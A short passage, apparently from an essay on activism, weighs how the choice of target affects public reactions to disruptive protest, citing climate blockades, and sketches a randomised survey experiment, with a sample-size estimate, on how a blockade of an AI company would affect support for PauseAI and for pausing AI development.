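The choice of target may matter too. Blocking a motorway delays thousands of strangers, while blocking OpenAI's doors mainly inconveniences its staff. Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022. It speculates that this was because the depot protests disrupted the public less than the M25 protests did.

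A researcher could test much of this by randomly assigning people to read about a blockade of an AI company, a lawful march or something unrelated, and telling half of each group that PauseAI rejects lawbreaking. Participants would then give their views on PauseAI and on a pause, and do so again a month later. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 16 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 820 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 4,900 in all, plus extra to make up for those who skip the second survey.
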